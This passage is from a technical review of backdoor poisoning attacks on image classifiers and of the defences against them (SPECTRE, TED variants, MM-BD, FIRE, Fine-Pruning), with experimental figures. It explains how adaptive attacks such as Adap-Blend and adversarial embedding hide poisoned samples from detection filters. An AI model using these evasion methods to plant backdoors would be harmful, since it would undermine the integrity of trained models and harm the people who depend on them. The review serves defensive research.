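SPECTRE rescales the representations in a similar way but needs no clean images. It has to estimate the clean variation from a class that contains the poison, and an ordinary covariance matrix would defeat the purpose, because the gap between the groups inflates the variance along it. After rescaling by that inflated variance, the square of the poisoned group's distance from the class average is

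(1 − ε)²Δ² / (σ² + ε(1 − ε)Δ²)

which never exceeds (1 − ε)/ε. With 250 poisoned samples beside 5,000 clean images, the poisoned group can therefore never be more than about 4.5 standard deviations away, however wide the gap is. A gap of 10σ would put it 4.0 standard deviations away. With the true clean covariance, the same gap would put it 9.5 away. A robust estimator aims at that clean covariance by limiting the influence that a minority of unusual points can have.

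The estimator's guarantee requires the clean representations to follow a bell curve and the number of images to be large compared with the square of the number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images, and the representations in *SPECTRE* had 4,096 dimensions, so the method first keeps only the k directions of greatest variance. No fixed k worked for every attack. With k = 100, SPECTRE removed 86.8% of the poisoned samples on average but only 4.0% in the worst case. A rule that chooses k from the data raised these figures to 98.2% and 87.1%.

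After rescaling, SPECTRE scores each image with a compromise between two simpler measures. The first, projection onto the single most variable direction, misses poison that spreads over several directions. The second, the total length of the representation, weights every direction equally, so noise in the rest can hide a signal confined to one direction. In a test with 500 poisoned samples, filtering by projection left 118 of them in the data, filtering by length left 3, and filtering by SPECTRE's score left none.

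The effect of the robust covariance is clearest for 250 poisoned samples. The figures are the numbers removed.

| Trigger | No rescaling | Ordinary covariance | Robust covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| One of three pixels in training, all three at test time | 0 | 119 | 245 |
| Periodic pattern | 2 | 105 | 248 |
| Corner patches on correctly labelled images | 246 | 239 | 250 |

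A poor filter can help the attacker. In the same experiments, poisoning with 125 single-pixel-trigger images gave a success rate of 63% without a filter and 83% after the plain spectral filter, which had removed clean images and kept the poisoned ones. After SPECTRE, the success rate was zero. The plain filter also failed against 250 single-pixel images, although it had mostly handled that number in Tran and colleagues' tests, so its reliability at low poisoning rates depends on details such as the trigger and the pair of classes.

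Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, later proved, in a simplified setting, a guarantee for a defence that uses SPECTRE. They describe the result as the first theoretical justification for filters based on robust covariance.

### The four filters against 150 payload samples

Qi and colleagues tested their two attacks and six earlier ones on CIFAR-10, training a small network, ResNet-20, from scratch on each poisoned dataset. Every attack used 150 payload samples, or 0.3% of the training set and about 3% of the target class. Adap-Blend also used 150 cover images, and Adap-Patch used 300.

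The earlier attacks include one that uses a small patch as its trigger, one that blends a picture into the image, and two, ISSBA and Dynamic, whose triggers vary from image to image. All figures except the silhouette scores are percentages averaged over three runs. Qi and colleagues trained networks with and without data augmentation and reported whichever result was better for the defence.

| Attack | Success before filtering | Removed by spectral filter | Removed by clustering | Removed by SCAn | Removed by SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE | Silhouette score |
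|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.9 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 0.47 |
| Blend | 89.0 | 53.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 5.7 | 0.26 |
| ISSBA | 95.3 | 63.5 | 0.0 | 91.8 | 100.0 | 1.0 | 0.39 |
| Dynamic | 97.5 | 87.8 | 30.6 | 62.9 | 99.8 | 7.7 | 0.44 |
| Label-consistent | 93.6 | 94.4 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 1.6 | 0.40 |
| TaCT | 96.5 | 62.9 | 33.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.7 | 0.29 |
| Adap-Blend | 76.5 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 69.0 | 0.11 |
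| Adap-Patch | 97.5 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.8 | 0.09 |

The strongest evidence comes from SPECTRE, which removed at least 96% of the payload samples for all six earlier attacks and almost none for the two adaptive ones. SPECTRE removes images only from the class it ranks as most suspicious, so a removal rate of zero could mean that it chose the wrong class, or that it chose the right one but removed only clean images.

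The zeros for activation clustering are much weaker evidence about the adaptive attacks, because the method also found nothing for Blend and ISSBA and only about a third of the payload samples for three other attacks. The poisoning rate probably explains much of this. K-means separates clean from poisoned images only if the gap between them is wide enough to make that split better than one along an unrelated direction in which the data are bell-shaped. The gap must exceed about 2.9σ if poisoned samples make up 31% of the class, as in Tan and Shokri's CIFAR-10 attack, but 7.9σ if there are 150 payload samples.

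A control experiment fits this explanation. With 300 poisoned samples, clustering removed 85.3% of them for Blend, 95.7% for Dynamic and 100% for the label-consistent attack, but still none for ISSBA. The control also counters the objection that Adap-Blend alters twice as many images as the other attacks. When the five attacks without cover images also used 300 poisoned samples, SPECTRE removed at least 98.7% of them.

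The silhouette scores in the table were between 0.26 and 0.47 for the earlier attacks and about 0.1 for the adaptive ones. These scores measure how well the true clean and poisoned groups separate, so they aren't comparable with the scores that activation clustering computes from its own clusters.

### Which part of the attack hides the poison

Qi and colleagues also ran Adap-Blend with half of its design missing, against SPECTRE.

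| Version of Adap-Blend | Success before filtering | Payload samples removed | Success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover images only | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Weaker, varied training triggers only | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| Both | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

Cover images alone hid most of the payload samples but removed much of the backdoor's strength. The weaker triggers restored some of that strength and hid the payload samples even better. SPECTRE still found 37.1% of the payload samples with 100 cover images, but none with 200 or more. Adding cover images also lowered the backdoor's success rate before filtering, from 89.0% with none to 56.5% with 450.

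Adap-Patch uses different patches from the earlier patch attack, but these alone don't explain its results, since SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the payload samples when the same patches were used without cover images. Random selection from all classes also matters. When Qi and colleagues gave TaCT the varied patches but kept its rule that only one source class triggers the backdoor, SPECTRE removed at least 90%.

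### How the number of poisoned samples matters

A data-only attacker has to use enough payload samples for the backdoor to work and few enough to stay hidden. Adap-Blend succeeded on 18.1% of triggered test images with 50 payload samples and on 58.2% with 100. Both attacks became much easier to detect as the number of payload samples approached 1,000. Qi and colleagues explain that the trigger then becomes so common that the network learns a strong signal for it despite the cover images.

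Using more payload samples also makes the poison easier to filter, even when the gap stays the same. A gap of Δ adds about 0.028Δ² to the variance of the target class at 150 payload samples and 0.139Δ² at 1,000, so a variance-based filter has about five times as much signal to detect. But a low poisoning rate alone doesn't hide an ordinary trigger. When the plain blended attack used only 50 poisoned samples, SPECTRE still removed 84.0% of them.

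A small increase in the share of poisoned training images can sharply raise an attack's success rate. Hammoud and Ghanem hid a trigger in the frequencies of an image, where the eye doesn't notice it. On CIFAR-10, their attack worked on 1.5% of test images when they poisoned 0.1% of the training set, and on 72.3% when they poisoned 0.2%. An attacker who can't test on the victim's network therefore risks poisoning slightly too few images.

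The poisoning rate also changes how early the network learns the backdoor. In experiments where many parties jointly trained a model on handwritten characters, Wang and colleagues found that the network learned the backdoor more slowly than the ordinary task when 3% of the parties were malicious, and faster when 25% were. The rapid early learning that *Anti-Backdoor Learning* reported may therefore not occur at low rates. Filters that leave a little poison behind are also risky, because in the same experiments, with 3% malicious parties, the backdoor's success rate approached 100% over 12,000 rounds of training under every existing defence tested, including SPECTRE.

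Tan and Shokri had 2,241 poisoned samples in the bird class, well above the number at which Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch can no longer hide theirs. An attacker who controls the training therefore seems able to hide many more poisoned samples, though no experiment compares the two kinds of attack at the same poisoning rate.

### Other datasets and networks

The pattern held on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. SPECTRE removed every payload sample of the plain blended attack but none of Adap-Blend's, although Adap-Blend's success rate was only 60.8% before filtering.

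The results on GTSRB are less clear. SPECTRE removed no payload samples from either adaptive attack, but it also removed none from Blend, Dynamic or TaCT, so its failure isn't evidence that the adaptation worked. The plain spectral filter did better, removing 43.0% of Adap-Blend's payload samples and 74.4% of Adap-Patch's, but it also removed 18% to 25% of the clean images. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the spectral filter removed more than half of the payload samples of both attacks and SPECTRE again removed none, so a defender can't assume that the newer filter is always better.

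### The difference that remains

The adaptive attacks leave some difference between the clean and poisoned samples. Qi and colleagues used the samples' true labels, clean or poisoned, to fit a support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary that best separates two labelled groups. The groups lay much closer together than under the earlier attacks, but their distributions on either side of the boundary still differed. Some of this difference may arise because the boundary was fitted to the same points it then sorted. A defender can't fit such a boundary without knowing which samples are poisoned, but if she had already identified some, she could use them to look for the rest.

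Qi and colleagues leave open whether a data-only attacker could remove the difference completely. They say that attackers who control training, including Tan and Shokri, have done so. That claim is too strong for at least one of Tan and Shokri's networks, the VGG on GTSRB, where clustering still partly separated the groups.

### Filters from 2025 and 2026

SCAn is still a standard point of comparison. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani, 2025) compares its filter with SCAn and two other defences. The method trains a model on the suspect data, finds the poisoned classes and extracts the important part of the trigger before it looks for individual poisoned images.

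Another approach inspects the data with a network that wasn't trained on it. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) combines the suspect model with CLIP, a model trained beforehand to match images with text, and treats a label as a warning sign if CLIP gives it a low probability. This makes sense against Adap-Blend, which still labels its payload trucks "bird". The paper's adaptive test used a wave-like trigger, randomly masked half its pieces and varied its opacity. The filter caught most of the strongly triggered samples but missed many weakly triggered ones. The test was easier for the defence than Qi and colleagues' because it changed only the trigger and poisoned 5% of the data, more than sixteen times the share of payload samples in their main experiment.

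*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports 98% detection accuracy against Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10. The backdoor in that test worked on 90.56% of triggered images, compared with 76.5% in Qi and colleagues' main experiment, so the two attacks probably differed in strength. *TED-LaST* (2025) also detects both adaptive attacks, using the outputs of many layers. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) repairs the weights of networks backdoored with strengthened versions of these attacks.

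*TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for multimodal data, assumes that an attacker can optimise away any feature a detector relies on, citing Tan and Shokri as well as Qi and colleagues. It also drops the fixed removal budget used by the spectral filter and SPECTRE. Qi and colleagues, like Tan and Shokri, set that budget from the true number of poisoned samples.

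## Detection from several layers and from class scores

Tan and Shokri's discriminator uses the output of a single layer, H(x), and so do the filters it defeats. A defender with the model can also examine earlier layers, or use only the scores the model gives each class. Neither approach needs the poisoned training set, so both suit a buyer who received a finished model from the attacker who trained it.

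### Why earlier layers can still show the backdoor

A truck with a white square in the corner is still a picture of a truck when it enters the network. If its representation lies among those of real birds at H(x), some earlier layer must have started moving it there. The layers before H(x) hold at least as much information as H(x) about how the truck differs from the birds.

For a small trigger, the architecture limits how early the move can happen. Each convolutional layer of VGG-19 computes an activation from a 3×3 block of neighbouring positions, so the effect of the 4×4 square spreads gradually. The following calculation is not from the published work. The square can affect a 6×6 block of the 32×32 positions (3.5%) after two convolutional layers, 5×5 of 16×16 (about 10%) after four layers and one halving of the resolution, and 77% of positions after eight layers. At all other positions,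 the activations are identical to those for the same truck without the square, however the attacker trained the network.

An attacker might respond by attaching discriminators to several layers, but making triggered trucks match real birds at the fourth layer would probably ruin the network's clean accuracy. Ordinary trucks would then also match real birds in the 90% of positions that the square can't reach, so the network could tell trucks from birds only with the help of the bottom right corner. This argument doesn't cover triggers that spread over the whole image, such as a faintly blended picture.

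A detector that uses earlier layers may still fail to separate triggered images from clean ones. Early layers may group images by colour or brightness rather than by class. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* measured how similar triggered images were to clean images of the target class, in the features that the network uses for that class. For a standard backdoor with a one-pixel trigger, the similarity at the fifth layer was 0.40, almost the same as the 0.42 among the target-class images. At the 17th layer, the figures were 0.27 and 0.71. The clearest difference therefore appeared late in the network, where adversarial embedding would remove it, and a defender who turns to earlier layers may have to work with a much smaller one.

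### Ranking neighbours layer by layer

Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED), which Mo, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, follows an input through the whole network. The defender needs access to the activations of every layer and a set of clean images with correct labels. For an input x that the model assigns to class c, she sorts the clean images at each layer l by their distance from x and records

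K_l(x) = the position of the first image in the list that belongs to class c

A real bird should have other birds nearby in most layers, so its ranks stay low. A triggered truck that the model calls "bird" starts among other vehicles and reaches the birds only in later layers. Here is a made-up example with four layers:

| Layer | Clean images nearest to a real bird | Rank | Clean images nearest to the triggered truck | Rank |
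|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | airplane, bird | 2 | truck, truck, ship, car, bird | 5 |
| 2 | bird | 1 | truck, truck, car, truck, ship, truck, bird | 7 |
| 3 | bird | 1 | truck, frog, bird | 3 |
| 4 | bird | 1 | bird | 1 |

The bird's path is (2, 1, 1, 1) and the truck's is (5, 7, 3, 1). The ranks are equal at the fourth layer, so all the evidence comes from the earlier layers. To evade TED, an attacker would have to change the truck's ranks in those layers too.

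An outlier detector then learns what clean paths look like. TED's two successors use principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which clean paths vary most. They then measure how far a new path departs from the average outside those directions. Suppose clean paths average (2, 1, 1, 1) and vary only in the first rank. A bird image with the path (4, 1, 1, 1) is then normal. The truck's path differs from the average by (3, 6, 2, 0). The 3 counts as ordinary variation, but the other differences give a squared error of 6² + 2² = 40, so the detector flags the image.

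### A separate detector for each class

*TED-LaST* (June 2025) identifies two weaknesses in TED. TED uses a single detector to learn the paths of all classes, so a path that would be odd for a bird can pass because it is normal for a frog. It also gives every layer equal weight, although some layers separate backdoored inputs from clean ones much better than others.

TED-LaST therefore fits a separate detector to each predicted class and weights the layers. To find the weights, it links each clean image to its nearest neighbours at each layer. It then calculates modularity, which compares the number of links within the class and within the rest of the data with the number expected by chance. It rescales the results for each class so that the layer with the clearest separation has a weight of 1 and the layer with the least clear separation has a weight of 0. It then multiplies each rank by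 its layer's weight.

The weights might help an attacker who uses adversarial embedding. Classes usually separate best in the last layers, which the attacker's discriminator affects most directly. Early layers, where the triggered truck still resembles a truck, could get weights close to zero.

The main tests used Qi and colleagues' two attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, and gave the defender 200 clean images per class. The threshold was set for a target false-positive rate of 5%. *TED-LaST* reports precision, the share of flagged inputs that carry the trigger, and the F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate. Each test used 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean inputs, so the rates below can be calculated from these two scores.

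| Dataset and attack | TED: triggered inputs flagged | TED: clean inputs flagged | TED-LaST: triggered inputs flagged | TED-LaST: clean inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Blend | 57% | 8% | 93% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch | 70% | 7% | 91% | 5% |
| GTSRB, Adap-Blend | 96% | 5% | 97% | 4% |
| GTSRB, Adap-Patch | 45% | 4% | nearly 100% | 4% |

Making the detectors class-specific seems to matter a good deal. Adding clean images from other classes to a detector's training data lowered its performance, and the first added class caused the largest drop.

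*TED-LaST* also introduces stronger attacks, which combine cover images and weakened training triggers with a trigger whose target class depends on the image's true class and the trigger's strength. In the hardest of these tests on CIFAR-10, TED-LaST detected about 80% of triggered inputs, compared with 44% for TED. However, the poisoned networks in this group of experiments had a clean accuracy of only 78% to 86%, so an owner might have rejected some of them for their low accuracy alone.

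If one input in 1,000 carries the trigger, a detector that catches 93% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones raises more than 50 false alarms for each correct one. The 94% precision in the Adap-Blend test depended on half of the inputs being triggered.

### A tube around each class

TED's ranks do not measure how far away the neighbours are. A triggered image can lie far from every clean image and still have a bird as its nearest neighbour, which gives it the best possible rank. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added a distance limit at each layer. It treats the clean images of a class as lying on a thin surface in latent space, with a tube around that surface.

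For each class, the method takes the half of that class's clean images closest to the input and finds the largest distance between any two of them. The tube's radius is the largest of these distances over all classes. If the nearest clean image of the predicted class is farther from the input than this radius, the method sets the input's rank to the total number of clean images, which is the worst possible rank.

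In the example above, suppose the defender has 50 clean images and the radius at the fourth layer is 6. If the nearest bird is 9 away from the triggered truck, the truck's rank at that layer changes from 1 to 50. But if adversarial embedding brought this distance below 6, the rank would stay at 1, and TED++ would again depend on the earlier layers.

Le and colleagues tested nine attacks on a ResNet-18 with only five clean images per class. They report the AUROC, the probability that a random triggered input gets a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

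| Attack on CIFAR-10 | TED | TED++ |
|---|---|---|
| Adap-Blend | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| TaCT | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Plain blended picture | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| WaNet (a slight warp of the image) | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Average of all nine | 0.83 | 0.97 |

The tube thus improved detection most where TED was weak and made it somewhat worse where TED already did well. With two clean images per class, TED++ averaged 0.95 and TED fell to 0.69. TED++ averaged 0.88 when 40% of the classes had no clean images and each of the others had five. Le and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate for these tests, and it can't be derived from the AUROC alone.

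They conclude that most layers clearly separate clean from poisoned samples even under Qi and colleagues' attacks, and that perfect inseparability in latent space has so far proved infeasible. The results support the first claim for those attacks, but the second is too broad. Four of the nine attackers controlled the training, but none used a discriminator to match latent representations. Tan and Shokri did use one, and in their VGG on CIFAR-10, clustering at H(x) did no better than chance. Matching representations at one layer doesn't make the samples inseparable throughout the network, but nobody has measured how far a determined attacker could extend the match to other layers.

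Neither successor was tested against an attacker who trained the network to produce normal ranks. Ranks change in jumps, which makes them awkward to use in a loss, but the attacker could instead penalise the distance from triggered images to the target class at each layer. With a small trigger, this would be hard in the first few layers. It is not known whether it would also be hard in the middle layers, which probably matter more for these detectors because they carry clearer information about class.

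### Detecting a backdoor from class scores

MM-BD, a detector that Wang, Xiang and colleagues published in 2024, needs no clean images and no triggered ones. It judges the model as a whole. For each class t, it searches for an input z, which need not look like a real image, that maximises the margin

g_t(z) − max over k ≠ t of g_k(z)

where g_k(z) is the model's score for class k before it converts the scores to probabilities. If one class reaches an unusually large margin, MM-BD flags that class as the target of a backdoor. The premise is that networks learn a trigger more strongly than they need to, so an input full of trigger features can raise the target's score further than ordinary features could.

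But a class with very distinctive ordinary features can also reach a large margin, which may cause a false alarm or hide the real target by making its margin look normal. Class subspace orthogonalization (December 2025) therefore penalises the search when it relies on the ordinary features of the class under test. The true target should then keep the part of its margin that comes from the trigger, while the other classes should have little margin left.

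In a made-up example, a linear model computes each class score as a weighted sum of three features, and the search may use any feature vector of length 1. The largest score a class can reach is then the length of its weight vector.

| Class | Weight on feathers | Weight on wheels | Weight on the square | Largest score | Largest score without ordinary features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird (target) | 6 | 0 | 5 | 7.8 | 5 |
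| Truck | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

The "truck" class looks more suspicious than "bird" when judged by the largest score. But when the search has to avoid feathers for "bird" and wheels for "truck", only "bird" still has a score.

In a real network, the defender doesn't know which features are ordinary, so she uses ten clean images per class to learn a mask over the last convolutional layer. She trains the mask so that the network can recognise the class from the features it keeps but not from the rest. The search then maximises the margin minus λ times the average similarity between the candidate's features and the masked features of the clean images, with negative similarities counted as zero and λ set to 400.

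This lowered the share of clean models that the detector wrongly flagged from 14% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 24% to 14% on GTSRB. Detection also improved for most attacks. The experiments used about the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still worked. Five clean images per class worked nearly as well as ten, but with only one, the false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 rose to 30%.

Adversarial embedding undermines the assumption behind both versions. If H turns a white square into the features of a bird, the square in the linear example no longer has a large weight of its own. Its effect passes through "feathers", and the bird's largest score is an unremarkable 6. Removing the ordinary features then also removes the backdoor's contribution. The modified detector can work only to the extent that triggered images don't fully match real birds.

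### The test on adversarial embedding

The class subspace paper tests this directly on ten CIFAR-10 networks with standard backdoors and randomly chosen target classes. The experimenters trained each network further with a discriminator, following Tan and Shokri's configuration. They then ran MM-BD and the modified version five times on each network, because the search starts from a random input. They counted a detection only if it also identified the correct target class. MM-BD detected none of the backdoors, while the modified version had a detection rate of 40%.

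That is 20 successes in 50 runs, but the runs involve only ten networks, and the paper doesn't give the results for each network. If the detector caught four networks in every run and always missed the other six, the sample is in effect four out of ten, and the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 12% to 74%. If all 50 runs were independent, the interval would be 26% to 55%. MM-BD's zero detections are compatible with a true rate of up to 31% in the first case and 7% in the second.

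The strength of the evidence for the improvement also depends on the breakdown. If all of the improvement came from four networks, a sign test on the ten pairs gives a p-value of 0.125, which is weak evidence. If the modified detector succeeded on every network in two runs out of five, the p-value is 0.002. False alarms can't explain much of the 40%, since the modified detector flagged only 4% of runs on clean CIFAR-10 models, and a false alarm would rarely name the right class.

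The paper also doesn't report how well the backdoors worked after the additional training. If the discriminator made some networks stop responding to their triggers, there was little left in those networks for the detectors to miss. Attack success rates for the ten networks would show whether this happened.

DRUPE, a related attack, gave similar results. It disguises poisoned samples in a pretrained feature extractor by spreading them out among the clean data. MM-BD detected 4% of the backdoors, and the modified version detected 60%. This is some independent evidence that hiding triggered images among clean ones defeats MM-BD and weakens the modified detector.

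The experimenters designed an attack against their own method, but the attacker controlled only the data. The target class was "dog" and the trigger was a piece of a dog's face, so that the trigger's features would be ordinary features of the class. At the strongest setting, triggered images were nearly as similar to real dogs as real dogs were to one another (0.64 compared with 0.67), but the detector still caught 90% of the backdoors. Adversarial embedding was far harder to detect, although it wasn't aimed at this detector. An attack that trained the network against the margin itself might be even harder to detect, but the paper doesn't test one.

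Data-only attackers could also lower the detection rate by adding correctly labelled images that contain the trigger, as in TaCT. For a patch trigger meant to work on a single source class, the rate fell from 96% without such images to 46% when they made up 0.3% of the training set.

The penalty uses features from the last convolutional layer, which gave the best results on standard backdoors. After adversarial embedding, an earlier layer might work better, because the trigger's features there should overlap less with those of the target class. This would be easy to test, but the experiment is missing.

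### Correcting inputs along the trigger's direction

*Kill it with FIRE* (February 2026) introduced FIRE, a method meant to recover the true class of a triggered input, whereas TED only flags the input. FIRE is based on the idea that a trigger shifts every image's representation in roughly the same direction at some layer. A defender who can estimate that shift can subtract it and use the remaining layers to classify the result.

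With a known trigger, she computes the average difference at layer l between triggered images and the same images without the trigger. Usually she doesn't know the trigger, so FIRE averages two substitutes:

- the mean representation of inputs that another detector has flagged, minus the mean of about 100 clean images
- the mean representation of the flagged inputs, minus the mean of blurred and recoloured copies of them, since such changes tend to damage the trigger more than the content

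It starts with the earliest layer and stops at the first correction that changes the predicted class. The defender needs the activations but doesn't alter the weights.

An experiment with known triggers shows how much the choice of layer matters. The figures are the percentages of triggered CIFAR-10 images that a network with four blocks of layers assigned to their true class after the correction.

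| Attack | Clean accuracy | After first layer | After block 1 | After block 2 | After block 3 | After block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 91.8 | 91.1 | 91.7 | 91.6 | 91.3 | 78.6 |
| Blended picture | 93.6 | 93.0 | 90.2 | 78.8 | 67.6 | 50.6 |
| WaNet | 91.2 | 13.3 | 7.3 | 89.7 | 87.4 | 60.0 |
| Input-aware (a different trigger for each image) | 91.3 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 22.4 | 88.1 |
| Blind | 80.2 | 74.3 | 76.0 | 76.5 | 69.0 | 4.3 |

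The last row, the most relevant to adversarial embedding, shows Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack, in which the attacker tampers with the loss. Correction after the final block almost never worked, but correction after block 2 recovered nearly the full clean accuracy. One would expect this pattern if the backdoor were hidden only in late layers. However, the paper doesn't state whether the attack included its optional evasion term, so the cause could be something else.

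Adversarial embedding can also remove the separation that FIRE depends on, which differs slightly from the one the filters need. If H places triggered trucks, ships and frogs among the real birds with nothing left to show which is which, the shift from "truck" to "bird" differs from the shift from "ship" to "bird", so no single direction can undo both. No correction at H(x) could then recover the true class, and guessing among nine equally common classes would be right 11% of the time. Matching the triggered images as a whole to the birds doesn't require losing the true classes, since triggered trucks could occupy one part of the bird region and triggered ships another. In either case, an earlier layer might still allow a repair.

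FIRE's dependence on another detector is a more immediate problem, because if adversarial embedding fools that detector, FIRE never receives the triggered inputs. The FIRE paper suggests SCALE-UP, which brightens an image and checks whether the prediction stays the same, but Le and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.76 for it against Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10.

False alarms also reduce FIRE's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it correctly classified an average of 73% of triggered images by the tenth flagged input, but 69% when a fifth of the flagged inputs were clean. If triggers were rare and the false-positive rate were 5%, nearly all flagged inputs would be clean. The estimated direction would then have little to do with the trigger, and the corrections could introduce new errors.

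The paper assumes an attacker with full control of training, but its seven attacks don't include adversarial embedding or any other method that trains the network to defeat FIRE. An attacker trying to do so would want the trigger to shift each image differently at every layer. The input-aware attack comes closest to this. On GTSRB, correction left accuracy under that attack 13 percentage points below accuracy on clean images, even with a known trigger and the best layer.

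## Removing the backdoor from the weights

FIRE and the TED detectors leave the backdoor in the weights, so the defender has to catch every triggered input. The defender could instead change the weights until the trigger stops working, which requires neither the poisoned dataset nor a way to tell triggered activations from clean ones. Pang and colleagues tried two such repairs on adversarial embedding, and both removed nearly all of its effect.

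### An independent test of adversarial embedding

*TrojanZoo* introduced an open-source platform of the same name for comparing backdoor attacks and defences under the same conditions. For each attack and setting, Pang and colleagues produced ten backdoored networks and tested each on 100 pairs of clean and triggered images. Their main experiments used CIFAR-10.

One repair was Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the network. The other was adversarial retraining, which searches for small pixel changes that raise the model's loss on a clean image and trains the model to classify the changed image correctly. If a trigger is another small change that misleads the model, this retraining should teach the model to ignore the trigger.

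| | Standard backdoor (BadNets) | Adversarial embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate without a defence | 93.3% | 95.3% |
| After Fine-Pruning | 10.4% | 10.8% |
| After adversarial retraining | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Change in clean accuracy from Fine-Pruning | −0.2 points | +0.3 points |
| Change in clean accuracy from adversarial retraining | −11.1 points | −10.5 points |

When there are ten classes, Pang and colleagues consider an attack to have failed if its success rate is near 10%, presumably because a tenth of the test images already belong to the target class. By that standard, both repairs disabled the backdoor.

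Fine-Pruning was the better choice. It took about 35 minutes per model, compared with nearly five hours for adversarial retraining, and barely changed clean accuracy. It is also unclear how much of adversarial retraining's effect came from its search for pixel changes. The search could alter each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, far less than a solid patch does, and the 50 epochs of extra training may have weakened the backdoor by themselves. An attacker who controls training can also prepare for adversarial retraining by using adversarial training from the start. Pang and colleagues did this with another attack, and the backdoor survived much better.

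Fine-Pruning didn't stop every attack. Latent Backdoor, which pulls triggered images towards a typical representation of the target class, still worked on 72% of them. IMC, which optimises the trigger and the network together, worked on 73%, and an attack that placed its trigger at random positions worked on 59%. Latent Backdoor has a similar aim to adversarial embedding and still worked, so Pang and colleagues may have tested a weak version of adversarial embedding.

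### How well the test hid the backdoor

The settings give some reason to think so. The discriminator's weight λ was 0.1, a hundredth of the default in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, although the two implementations may scale the loss differently. By default, 1% of the data was poisoned, compared with 5% in Tan and Shokri.

Pang and colleagues also measured how far clean and triggered images activate different neurons. In the layer before the output, they took the set C of the most active neurons on clean images and the set T of the most active ones on triggered images, and computed

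neuron separation = 1 − |T ∩ C| / |T ∪ C|

The separation is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have no neuron in common. It was 0.03 for a clean network, 0.59 for BadNets and 0.54 for adversarial embedding. The two sets therefore shared about 63% of their neurons under adversarial embedding, hardly more than the 58% under BadNets. After Fine-Pruning, the separation fell to 0.18 and 0.20.

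This result suggests that the discriminator achieved little but can't establish it, because the measure compares triggered images with clean images of every class. Even if the discriminator had made triggered trucks indistinguishable from birds to the network, the separation could still be large, since the trucks would activate the neurons for "bird" while clean images as a whole would activate neurons for all ten classes. A comparison with clean images of the target class alone would have been more informative.

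*TrojanZoo* lists activation clustering and spectral signatures as ways to detect triggered inputs at test time, but reports detection results only for two other input filters, STRIP and NEO. STRIP mixes an input with clean images and checks whether the prediction stays the same, while NEO covers part of the image and checks whether the prediction changes. At a false-positive rate of 5%, STRIP caught 7% of triggered images under both BadNets and adversarial embedding, while NEO caught 29% under BadNets and 28% under adversarial embedding. Neither filter examines latent representations, so the discriminator used in adversarial embedding would probably make little difference.

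The platform includes a test that Tan and Shokri omitted, Neural Cleanse's search for an unusually small mask. An anomaly score above 2 counts as suspicious, and the target class averaged 2.67 under adversarial embedding and 3.08 under BadNets. ABS, which looks for neurons that sharply raise the score of one class, gave adversarial embedding a score of 8.45 and BadNets 3.02. So a defender could have rejected many of these models without repairing them.

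### Why pruning failed before and worked here

The *TrojanZoo* results don't contradict Tan and Shokri's finding that their networks resisted pruning, because the two experiments tested different defences. Tan and Shokri's defender ranked neurons by their response to the trigger and stopped after pruning. In *TrojanZoo*, Fine-Pruning ranked neurons by their activity on clean images, pruned 95% of them and then fine-tuned the network. The experiments also used different networks, triggers and shares of poisoned images.

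Training length may matter as much as any of these. The default in *TrojanZoo* was 50 epochs, whereas Tan and Shokri needed 30 to evade the filters and 1,000 to evade pruning. Pang and colleagues may therefore have repaired networks that would have evaded the filters but that Tan and Shokri would have expected pruning to defeat.

Fine-tuning probably explains part of the difference too. Pang and colleagues tested it without pruning on BadNets with a faint trigger, which worked on 72.4% of images. Training only the final classifier, C, left the rate at 72.3% because H still turned the trigger into a signal for the target class. Training the whole network lowered it to 30.4%. This should apply even more strongly to adversarial embedding. If H places triggered trucks among real birds, C can't reject the trucks without also rejecting birds, so the repair has to change H.

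Running Fine-Pruning on the VGG network that Tan and Shokri trained for 1,000 epochs would help separate these explanations. Both experiments would also need to use the same version of the defence, because implementations called Fine-Pruning can differ. Xu, Liu and colleagues ran Fine-Pruning on BadNets with the same dataset and a ResNet18, the network that Pang and colleagues mainly used. Afterwards, 71.7% of triggered images were still classified as the target class, compared with 10.4% in *TrojanZoo*. Xu, Liu and colleagues gave their defender 5% of the training data. Pang and colleagues set aside 40% of each dataset for fine-tuning, so their defender may have had far more clean images.

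### What a backdoor does to the weights

Newer repairs use other clues to decide what to change. To see whether backdoors leave such clues, Xu, Liu and colleagues measured how strongly each channel (a group of neurons that apply the same weights at different positions in the image) responds to the trigger. For channel k, they computed

TAC_k = average over clean images x of ‖f_k(x) − f_k(x′)‖

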